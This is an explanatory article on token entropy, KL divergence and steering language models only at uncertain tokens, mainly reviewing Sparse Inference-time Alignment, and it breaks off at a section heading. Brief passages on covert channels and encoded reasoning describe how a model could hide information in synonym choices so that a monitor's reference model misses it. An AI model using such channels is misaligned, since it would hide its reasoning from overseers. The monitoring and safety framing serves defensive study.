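# Steering Language Model Outputs Only at High-Entropy Tokens: Sparse Interventions, Watermarks, Hidden Messages and Monitoring

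## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain at a token?

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every entry. At most positions one entry gets nearly all the probability, but at a minority of positions several entries share it. Much work on controlling and inspecting language models concerns these uncertain positions. Developers can change a model's behaviour there without retraining it (steering) or place an identifying pattern there (watermarking), and monitors can search there for hidden messages or hidden reasoning. These uses share the idea that changing a choice between several likely tokens disturbs the text less than replacing a token that was nearly certain. Interventions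 should therefore tend to be concentrated at the uncertain tokens.

Intervening only where a model is uncertain requires a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is token entropy, which is easy to compute. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens, but not whether those tokens differ in meaning, so it is easy to read too much into it.

### From probabilities to a token

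The model itself never picks a token. Its output at each step is a list of raw scores (logits), one for every vocabulary entry. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, a lecture of August 2026, puts current vocabularies at about 250,000 entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. A lower temperature moves probability towards the highest-scoring token, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. If two tokens have probabilities of 98% and 2% at T = 1, raising T to 2 changes them to 87.5% and 12.5%, while lowering it to 0.5 leaves the second with about 0.04%. Two tokens at 50% each stay there at any temperature above zero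 because their scores are equal.

The sampler is the program that draws the token. In its simplest form, it lays the candidates end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose segment contains that number. Many samplers first discard unlikely candidates, for example by keeping only the 100 with the highest scores. The random numbers usually come from an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. If the model, prompt and seed are fixed, the output should be repeatable, though Raschka found that one program for running models locally did not always repeat its output.

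Raschka contrasts two prompts. After "the capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability is on "Berlin". In a demonstration where "Berlin" had a probability of 99.9%, it came up 9,997 times in 10,000 draws. After a sentence about today's cold weather, "gray" and "overcast" are about equally likely, so the word sampled depends on the random seed. One seed always yields "overcast" and another always yields "gray".

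An intervention can therefore either change the probabilities or leave them unchanged and replace the source of the random numbers. Anthropic's watermark for its Claude models replaces the source of the random numbers, so it needs no retraining.

### Entropy, surprisal and KL divergence

Token entropy comes from information theory. For one position it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

with the sum again over the vocabulary. Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits and natural logarithms give nats; 1 nat is 1.44 bits. For the 98/2 choice the sum is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14 bits. For a 50/50 choice it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, exactly 1 bit. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it has no ceiling at 1 bit, since more candidates can share.

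| Probabilities of the candidates | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| four at 25% each | 2.00 | 1.39 |

A token is uncertain if its position has high entropy and predictable if its position has low entropy. There is no mathematical cutoff between the two, so each study sets its own threshold. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) call the positions above their threshold "decision points".

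Entropy describes a position before the draw. Surprisal describes the token that the sampler then drew:

surprisal(v) = −log₂ p(v)

In the 98/2 case, the likely token has a surprisal of 0.03 bits and the unlikely one 5.64 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability, which here comes to 0.14 bits. The surprisal of the token that appears in the text can differ from the entropy at that position. A surprisal of 5.64 bits is unusual where the entropy was 0.14 bits, but normal where the model had spread its probability evenly over fifty candidates.

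The third quantity, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far an intervention has moved the probabilities. If p is the original distribution and q the altered one,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log₂ (q(v)/p(v))

KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed. Moving a 50/50 choice to 75/25 gives a divergence of 0.19 bits, while moving from 75/25 to 50/50 gives 0.21, because the order of the two distributions matters. KL divergence is a natural measure of the size of an intervention because it is also the average evidence per token that the text came from q, for an observer who knows both distributions, so an intervention with a small KL divergence is hard to notice.

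### How entropy is distributed in real text

The most cited measurement is of chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled more than a million tokens at temperature 1 from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as it worked through problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 at only 20%.

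The paper writes "log" without a base, but its entropy figures are very probably in nats, because Wang and colleagues adapted their code from verl, an open-source training library that computes entropy with natural logarithms. The upper threshold is then 0.97 bits, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens, and the lower one is close to that of a 99.9/0.1 choice. If the figures are in bits instead, the upper threshold corresponds to a choice of about 82/18. With either unit, half of the tokens in this text were almost fully determined before sampling.

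*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same skew, with the 60% of tokens lowest in entropy adding almost nothing to the total. An average over a whole passage summarizes such a distribution poorly. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this objection to choosing training examples by average entropy, since a long routine stretch can obscure a few hard choices.

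Wang and colleagues also ranked tokens that occurred more than 100 times by their average entropy. Words that connect one step to the next, such as "however", "wait", "unless", "thus" and "because", ranked highest, along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "given". Word endings, fragments of source code and pieces of mathematical expressions ranked lowest. Entropy is measured at each position, so the same word can appear at an uncertain position in one sentence and a predictable one in another.

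*HTPO* (2026) found the same pattern of words when Qwen3-8B answered a different set of mathematics problems, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also describes it. The pattern mostly persists through training. When Wang and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after. Such training mostly changes the model's output at uncertain tokens. Akgül and colleagues compared four models trained this way with their three base models and found that the first-choice token differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, where the base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere.

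Nearly all of this evidence comes from models solving mathematics problems, and much of it from the Qwen family, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Mathematical working is full of notation that leaves little room for variation, so there is no reason to expect the 50% and 20% figures to hold for an essay or a chat reply, although the general skew may well hold. Studies also compute entropy differently. Some researchers have access only to the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which they rescale to sum to one.

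### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about meaning

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 each to "gray" and "overcast" when describing the weather, and to "yes" and "no" when asked whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. Token entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but the sampled token matters to the reader only in the second, where it determines the advice.

Semantic entropy separates uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, and group them by meaning. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as a single answer. They then compute entropy over the groups instead of the wordings. The weather example has a semantic entropy of 0 bits, and the medical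 example still has 1 bit.

In tests by Farquhar and colleagues over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted which of a model's answers were wrong better than the entropy of the wording did. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and the entropy of the wording 0.691, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Grouping answers by meaning needs judgement, however. In one of their examples, the procedure treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, and so measured uncertainty where there was hardly any. Semantic entropy also describes whole answers, and computing it requires generating many of them. Token entropy can be computed at every step from the probabilities the model has already produced, so methods that act during generation mostly use it.

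High-entropy tokens can reflect uncertainty about wording as well as meaning, because entropy doesn't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues call their high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think each one opens different paths for the reasoning. To test this, they used one temperature for tokens above the 0.672 entropy threshold and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it at the predictable ones. Raising it at the uncertain tokens worked much better than raising it at the predictable ones, which could reduce the output to nonsense. They later trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The temperature experiment shows that the uncertain tokens tolerate and need variety as a group, but not that each one opens different paths for the reasoning.

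Many high-entropy tokens do not mark a consequential decision. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for single tokens that change the outcome of a text, and started from the expectation that most of the likely substitutions would change only the surface. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position split between "company" and "company's", where entropy is high but the choice is inconsequential. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens that set out a plan for the solution and compared them with the top 30% of tokens by entropy. Most planning tokens were in the high-entropy group, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

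Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, give the most exact account of the mixture. They divide the vocabulary into connectives and formatting on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If s is the total probability of the first set, the entropy at a position splits exactly into three terms:

H = H(connective or content) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

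At the end of a step, a model may be evenly split between writing "Wait" and carrying on, and unsure which connective to use, even though it has settled on the next number. Papamichalis and Ruane construct a case in which a position with a content entropy of 0.08 nats ranks above one with 1.34 nats because the first has so much uncertainty about connectives. In models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, this kind of uncertainty about connectives drove the ranking of 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth.

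Connectives can change the reasoning that follows them. "Wait", for example, can send a solution back to an earlier step. Papamichalis and Ruane found that, in one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information about the first content token after it. Sometimes, though, the choice between connectives is only a matter of style, and high entropy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

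Low-entropy tokens can also carry important content. Digits in mathematical working are predictable, partly because there are only ten of them, yet they hold much of the substance. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio et al., 2026) deleted most of a model's reasoning and had it answer from what remained. Keeping the low-entropy tokens seemed to work well on mathematics because they included numbers. When the researchers also restored the model's original internal states at the tokens they kept, numbers alone recovered almost the full accuracy with 10% to 20% of the text. Low-entropy tokens without the numbers did worse than a random selection.

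A predictable token can also be false. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it with little entropy of either kind. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token and semantic uncertainty because they detect different errors, but still finds consistently confident mistakes hard to detect.

### What an open choice can carry

A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that someone with the right key can recognise. Steganography hides a message in text that looks ordinary. Both can work entirely through choices between synonyms, such as "gray" or "overcast", and these choices suit them better because the reader doesn't care which word appears. Steering usually needs choices that affect meaning, since its purpose is to change what the text says or does.

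A covert channel is a way to pass information unnoticed through something not meant to carry it, such as a summary that one AI system writes for another. Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a model writes out in a form readers cannot understand.

Sparse interventions, watermarks, hidden messages and monitoring all depend on tokens where more than one option is likely. Raschka's weather passage has seven places with two interchangeable wordings, which makes 128 possible texts. If both wordings are equally likely in each place, the seven choices together hold 7 bits, enough to encode one character in basic ASCII. If one wording has a 98% probability in each place, they hold only about 1 bit in total. Aaronson, a computer scientist who devised an early watermark for language models at OpenAI in 2022, points out in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the token after "2+2=" has almost no entropy,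 which leaves almost no room for a watermark.

Whether a token is "open" depends on the model. A watermark uses the probabilities of the model that writes the text. An outside monitor may have only a reference model, a trusted model whose probabilities it uses for comparison, and the reference model can disagree with the writing model. If the writing model has learned to describe the sky as "overcast" whenever an intermediate result is odd and "gray" whenever it is even, its entropy at that word may be close to zero, while the reference model still gives the two words equal probability.

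## Why does a change cost less where the model is uncertain?

An operator can change a model's choice by forcing a particular token, or by shifting the probabilities and letting the sampler draw. KL divergence measures how far either method moves the distribution from the model's original one. Forcing token v puts all the probability on v, so the divergence is log(1/p(v)), which is the token's surprisal. That is 1 bit for a token that had a 50% chance and 5.64 bits for one that had a 2% chance. For an observer who knows which token the operator would force, seeing it doubles the odds that the operator interfered in the first case and multiplies them by 50 in the second.

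### The cost of a partial change

Suppose the operator instead adds 2 to one token's score at temperature 1, an operation that some watermarks also use. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the token's odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.39. In a 50/50 choice the odds go from 1:1 to 7.39:1, which is a probability of 88.1%. The cost is

0.881 × ln(0.881/0.5) + 0.119 × ln(0.119/0.5) = 0.499 − 0.171 = 0.33 nats

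Adding 2 to the score of a 2% token raises it only to 13.1%. That costs less, 0.14 nats, but it also achieves much less: 11 percentage points instead of 38. For the same 38 points, the operator has to add about 3.5 to the score and take the token to 40.1%, which costs

0.401 × ln(0.401/0.02) + 0.599 × ln(0.599/0.98) = 1.202 − 0.295 = 0.91 nats

or nearly three times as much as at the uncertain token.

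| Intervention | Probability before | Probability after | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force the token | 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Force the token | 2% | 100% | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| Add 2 to its score | 50% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Add 2 to its score | 2% | 13% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Add 3.5 to its score | 2% | 40% | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| Ban the token | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Ban the token | 2% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

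The last row is an exception, because banning a token can have a low cost even where the model is nearly certain. Promoting an unlikely token there has a high cost, but banning a token with probability p has a cost of −log(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small.

### The general rule

Steering usually involves more than one favoured token. Let V(v) be the value of writing token v, for example the score that the finished text can be expected to get if the model writes v and carries on. The operator wants a high average value without moving far from the model's own distribution p, and so looks for the distribution that maximises

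average value − KL divergence from p / β

Here the divergence is in nats, and β sets how much of it the operator will accept in exchange for value. The best distribution is

q(v) = p(v) × exp(β × V(v)) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding 2 to one token's score is the special case where that token has value 1, all others have value 0 and β is 2.

This exponential form is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply it to language models at selected tokens. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof that it is optimal. For any distribution r that the operator might choose, the objective works out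 as

ln(Z)/β − KL(r‖q)/β

The first term doesn't depend on r. The second can only reduce the total, and it vanishes only when r equals q.

For gentle steering, the rule simplifies further. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that, as β rises, the KL divergence grows at a rate of β times the variance of the value under q. While β is small, q is still close to p and the variance has hardly changed, which gives

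gain in average value ≈ β × Var(V)

cost in nats ≈ β² × Var(V) / 2

*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) derives the same leading term for the gain. The variance, Var(V), is taken over the model's candidates, each weighted by its original probability. Combining the two lines gives a cost of gain² / (2 × Var(V)), so a given gain costs less where the variance is larger.

If one favoured token has value 1 and all others have value 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the favoured token's probability. The variance is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0196 when p is 2%, so a very small increase in p costs about 13 times as much at the predictable token. The ratio was lower in the 38-point example because the variance at the 2% token rises as p increases.

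KL divergence adds up across the positions in a text. If the choices at different positions don't affect one another's value, an operator with a fixed limit on total KL divergence does best by using the same β everywhere. The change is then largest where the variance is largest, without a gate to select those positions.

The concentrated changes that Akgül and colleagues found after reinforcement learning fit this rule, since such training often optimises a reward with a KL penalty of this kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the probability of each token in a model's output before and after such training. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the size of its change was 0.95. The higher-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top 5% accounted for half of it. The measurement covers only mathematical text. Some of the pattern also arises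 because a token that already has 99.9% of the probability can hardly gain any.

A large change in a token's probability also doesn't show that the token mattered. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how token probabilities changed when a model received extra information about the answer. The largest changes fell on easily replaceable words such as "But", "So" and "Wait". With one kind of information, 80 of the 100 tokens that appeared most often among the large increases were also among the 100 that appeared most often among the large decreases.

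### Uncertain tokens and consequential tokens

The variance in the rule is the variance of value, which entropy doesn't measure. If the operator likes "gray" and "overcast" equally well, that variance is zero no matter how evenly the model is split between them, and the optimal q equals p for every β.

The opposite case is a position where one token has 99% of the probability and the other leads to serious harm, so the entropy is only 0.08 bits. If the operator values the harmful continuation at −100 and the other at 0, the variance in value is 99, almost 400 times that of a 50/50 choice between values of 0 and 1. The sensible intervention is to ban the harmful token, which gives a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the original distribution. A gate that intervenes only at high entropy would not ban it.

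Such extreme cases require values with a very wide range. If the value is the probability of a correct final answer, for example, it lies between 0 and 1, and a token with 98% of the probability limits the variance to at most 0.0196. Low entropy then rules out a large gain from gentle steering, although high entropy does not guarantee one. Entropy is therefore a reasonable first filter. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) makes the related argument that higher entropy means more candidates worth exploring. However, to conclude that such positions need more computation, the paper has to assume that the value of the continuation changes smoothly with the next-token probabilities.

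A token is consequential if its likely alternatives lead to different outcomes. Testing this generally requires sampling many continuations from each alternative.

### Measuring outcomes token by token

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers had the model write one answer, taking the most likely token at each step. They then went back to every token, substituted each alternative that had at least a 5% chance, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The researchers weighted these by the probability of the path that led to them, which gave the probability of each final answer at each position, given the text so far. Analysing one response took about a million tokens, so the study covered only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

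In many responses, the outcome distribution stayed fairly stable and then changed abruptly. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia Sara" and the distribution became concentrated on that wrong answer. Some changes came at tokens that look unimportant. In a word problem about electricity use, the distribution of answers depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

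A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a letter puzzle, 43% of responses to MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test), 7% of stories, and none of the responses in which the model tracked coin flips.

The researchers also estimated the chance that a response would finish without the sampler drawing an alternative token that would greatly change the distribution of outcomes. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Each such alternative may be unlikely, but the risks accumulate. With a 5% risk at each of 40 tokens, the chance of avoiding them all is 13%. Because the researchers skipped alternatives with a probability below 5%, they could not detect a consequential token with a 2% chance of being drawn.

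Thirty continuations give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 9 percentage points if the true share of an answer is 50%. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Forking Fast* with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They used 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for two of the questions. With that much data, the outcome distribution became smooth at almost all positions but still changed sharply at a few, so much of the smaller movement in curves based on fewer samples was sampling noise. On this evidence, most tokens, probably including most uncertain ones, have little effect on the answer. However, the continuations were fairly short, and longer or open-ended tasks may behave differently.

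Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives an example of how consequential tokens differ in entropy. It tracks GPT-4o's chance of solving a mathematics problem, initially 31%, by sampling 529 continuations after each token of a solution. At one point the model wrote "negative" (probability 0.31, against 0.66 for "product"), and success became likely. Later it wrote "(a" (probability 0.12, against 0.88 for "(b"), and failure became likely again. Many other tokens in the solution had a lower probability than "negative" but had little effect.

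The entropy at the "(a" position was about 0.37 nats. A gate set to the 0.672 threshold of Wang and colleagues would have skipped it, although the token put the whole solution at risk. According to the report, such tokens are often not mistakes and may start a valid method that the model is less likely to complete correctly.

### How well does entropy find consequential tokens?

Researchers disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks. Wang and colleagues define forking tokens by their entropy, whereas *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* defines them by their effect on the outcome. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* finds no consensus on the question in earlier work.

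Swapping tokens in a correct solution is one way to compare the two definitions. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, replaced each token with the model's second choice, and separately with its third, and let the model finish. They called the original token critical if both replacements led to a wrong answer. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" left the answer correct, but replacing "consider" with "break" made it wrong. Critical tokens typically made up less than 12% of the text. Five models trained on only these tokens scored 1.4 to 5.0 points higher, on average across eleven mathematics tests, than when trained on the same share of high-entropy tokens.

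In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a similar swap on 500 solutions and ranked the tokens by several measures. At every cutoff, ranking by entropy found fewer of the tokens whose replacement changed the result than ranking by measures of influence on the final answer. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) reports almost no correlation (magnitude below 0.07) between a token's entropy and how much knocking it out harmed a model's reasoning.

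These tests make entropy look like a worse guide to steering than it is, because they ignore how improbable the forced token is. If the first choice has a probability of 99.9%, the second has a surprisal of at least 10 bits, and the model would almost never choose it by itself. A digit in a calculation can be critical in this sense without being a practical place to intervene. The results matter more for deciding which parts of a solution to protect or to learn from.

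Some evidence also supports using entropy alongside other signals. *TIDE* (2026) scores each token by multiplying its entropy by a measure of how far it deviates, and this combined score found pivotal tokens better than deviation alone. Disturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5%. *TIP* (2026), which studies how a student model learns from a teacher, explains why a second signal helps. Selecting tokens by entropy alone misses those where the student is confident but wrong, and comparison with the teacher recovers them. In steering, *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) found that gates that respond to how far the text is from the target behaviour produced a larger shift than an entropy gate with the same budget.

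The positions where a model is most uncertain can be uninteresting. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy with the 1% that had the lowest probability when sampled. The high-entropy group consisted mostly of line breaks and terms such as "sqrt" and "times". The low-probability group often contained "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps", which can turn the reasoning in a new direction.

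A practical compromise is to choose candidate positions by entropy and then test them. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* takes the positions with the highest entropy, substitutes other likely tokens and keeps the positions where enough of the continuations end in a different answer. In a task of matching figures in company reports, one position it kept was a choice between "2024" and "2023". This procedure removes choices of wording that don't affect the answer, but it can't find a token that does affect the answer at a position the entropy filter excluded.

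### Steering before and after the answer is settled

If steering depends on having several possible outcomes that differ in value, it should stop working once one outcome is almost certain. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. At each token, they measured the distribution of possible outcomes and compared it with how easily they could steer the model towards a chosen answer from that token onwards.

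To build a steering vector, they collected 500 responses that ended in the chosen answer and 500 that did not, averaged the model's internal activations in each group, and took the difference between the averages. They added this vector to the activations at one token and every token after it, then sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that reached the chosen answer, minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

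In the main example, a seller makes a 10% profit on a book at a price of 27.50, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model answered with a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the 114th token, where the model wrote "loss". At that token, the outcome distribution shifted sharply towards the wrong answer, and steering success fell almost to zero.

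In this example, steering success tended to be higher at positions where the model was more likely to reach the chosen answer without steering. The correlation was 0.57, with both quantities on logarithmic scales, and the average over four examples was 0.64. The variance rule predicts this kind of relationship. If the chosen answer has value 1 and every other answer has value 0, the variance over final answers is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the chosen answer without steering. This variance increases with P until P reaches 50%.

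Zur and colleagues tested only four examples, and they picked questions on which the model was undecided. They sampled ten continuations per position, so their estimates are noisy, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. They measured uncertainty about the final answer and did not test token entropy. After writing "loss", a model may still be quite uncertain about how to word its conclusion, but that uncertainty doesn't make the answer easier to change. Because the steering continued to the end of each response, the experiment shows how late an operator can start steering, but not whether a brief intervention at one uncertain token would be enough.

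Zur and colleagues also tried to estimate the outcome distribution with less computation by training a linear probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal activations, on ten algebra questions. The KL divergence between the probe's predictions and the measured distribution was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with those of a different model, Google's Gemma-2 2B, reading the same text. Always guessing the most common answer gave 0.85. Much of the information about which answer Llama would reach was therefore in the text, but Llama's activations contained some that Gemma's did not.

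## Does steering only at uncertain tokens work as well as steering everywhere?

The exponential rule makes its largest changes where the likely tokens differ most in value, so it usually changes predictable tokens very little, while a gate leaves them unchanged. If an operator knew the exact value of every token, adding a gate to this rule could only worsen the trade-off between value and KL divergence. In practice, operators estimate the value, usually with a second model that makes mistakes and takes time to run. Skipping most tokens might then save computation and avoid some of the mistakes.

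### How Sparse Inference-time Alignment works

Hu and colleagues built Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA) to make a model's responses more harmless, helpful and honest. SIA uses a value model, a second network that reads an unfinished response and estimates how good the finished one will be. The value model is a language model, normally the same size as the one being steered, with an added output layer that produces a single number. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 117,000 responses, each scored by a reward model (a network that estimates how much people would like a response).

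The reward model scores only complete responses, so the value model has to learn how much each part contributed. Some earlier methods trained it to predict the final score R after every token. That pushes all the predictions for a response towards the same number, and a value model that rates everything alike is no help in choosing the next token. Hu and colleagues required only the average prediction to match the score:

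loss = ( (1/T) × Σ V(t) − R )²

T is the number of tokens in the response and V(t) is the predicted value after token t. The predictions can now differ from token to token, but matching the average doesn't guarantee that the right tokens get the credit. To check this, the researchers inserted the nonsense phrase "Banana elephant purple" into responses. When the phrase came halfway through, a value model based on Qwen3-1.7B rated it 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the text, compared with 1.3 under the older training method. The older method produced the larger gap only when the phrase came at the very start.

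At each token, SIA then works as follows:

1. The language model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. The gate compares the token entropy with a threshold. If the entropy is below it, the sampler draws from the original probabilities.
3. If the entropy is above the threshold, the value model scores the text with each of the ten likeliest candidates appended.
4. The program reweights the candidates by the exponential rule, exp(β × V), with β normally set to 1, and the sampler draws from the result.

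Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the value model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. Steering changes the probabilities to 12.5%, 29.7% and 57.8%, so the least likely candidate becomes the most likely.

The third step takes most of the computation. If the value model is as large as the language model, scoring ten candidates takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Steering only a fifth of the tokens avoids four fifths of that extra computation.

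### Entropy compared with other gates

Hu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which tokens to steer, always with the same value model:

- **Entropy:** steer tokens whose entropy is above a threshold, or whose entropy is high relative to that of the token before.
- **Position:** steer only the first tokens of the response, up to a fixed number.
- **Attention:** steer when the model's attention at the previous token reached unusually far back in the text.
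- **Random:** steer each token with a fixed probability.

The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 100 prompts each from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Varying the thresholds allowed a comparison of the gates when each steered the same share of the text.

The gate based on the current token's entropy did best over nearly the whole range, and the random gate did worse in every setting. Both used the same value model on the same share of tokens, so the difference shows that the choice of tokens matters for this kind of steering. This would make sense if nearly all the useful changes lie at the most uncertain 20% of tokens. An entropy gate could then reach them by steering 20% of the text, while a random gate steering the same share would reach only about a fifth of them.

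The position gate was competitive on harmful requests when it steered few tokens, but it soon stopped improving as it steered more, and it did poorly on general instructions. Hu and colleagues found that uncertain tokens come mostly near the start of responses to harmful requests, where the model may begin to refuse or comply, but are spread more evenly in responses to general instructions. Unlike a position gate, an entropy gate can adapt to this difference. The attention gates gave less consistent gains.

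### Steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and added TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Nearly all the models scored best when 20% to 80% of tokens were steered. Steering about 20% was usually enough to match a method that generates eight complete responses and picks the best, and it took roughly a quarter of the computation.

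On most tests, Qwen3 base models with 20% to 40% of tokens steered matched the versions that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. Steered Llama base models remained well behind their trained versions on helpfulness and honesty. Without steering, their output was repetitive and often copied the prompt. SIA can only choose among the base model's ten highest-ranked candidates, so it can't make up for a lack of good ones.

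The difference between steering everywhere and steering only at uncertain tokens was small. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the overall quality of responses to 100 prompts from each test set on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Model and prompts | No steering | Every token | Uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
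| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

They also scored the responses with a reward model. Across both judges, steering every token did slightly better in five of six comparisons on harmful requests, and steering only uncertain tokens did better in five of six on general instructions. This supports the claim that sparse steering lowers quality very little. There is less support for the claim that sparse steering is better, and if either method is safer, it is steering everywhere.

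When sparse steering does work better, Hu and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the value model and the language model, and to noise in the value model's scores. The exponential magnifies errors in those scores. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the value model overrates the second by 5 points. The second token's weight grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. A gate prevents this by not using the value model where the language model is nearly certain.

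Several of their other results fit this explanation. When every token was steered, raising β lowered both Qwen models' scores on general instructions, while sparse steering worked well at higher values of β. Steering more than a certain share of tokens made the output distribution less certain again, which they attribute to noise overriding predictable tokens. When they used small value models to guide larger language models, the best share of tokens to steer was often lower. A small value model probably makes more mistakes, so steering fewer tokens would make sense.

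The best entropy threshold was typically near 1.0 across models and tasks. Harmful requests led to higher entropy, so the same threshold steered more of the text. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm. If the unit is nats, as is usual in such software, 1.0 is the entropy of an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. A 50/50 choice between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so a threshold of 1.0 would leave it unsteered, even if the question were whether a drug is safe in pregnancy.

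Hu and colleagues caution that high-entropy positions may be unrelated to safety and that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later in the text. The reward model that judged the main results comes from the same Skywork family as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o provides a useful check, but only on a small sample. Responses were also limited to 256 tokens, so the experiments don't test how errors would build up over a long piece of reasoning.

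### Guidance away from an error message

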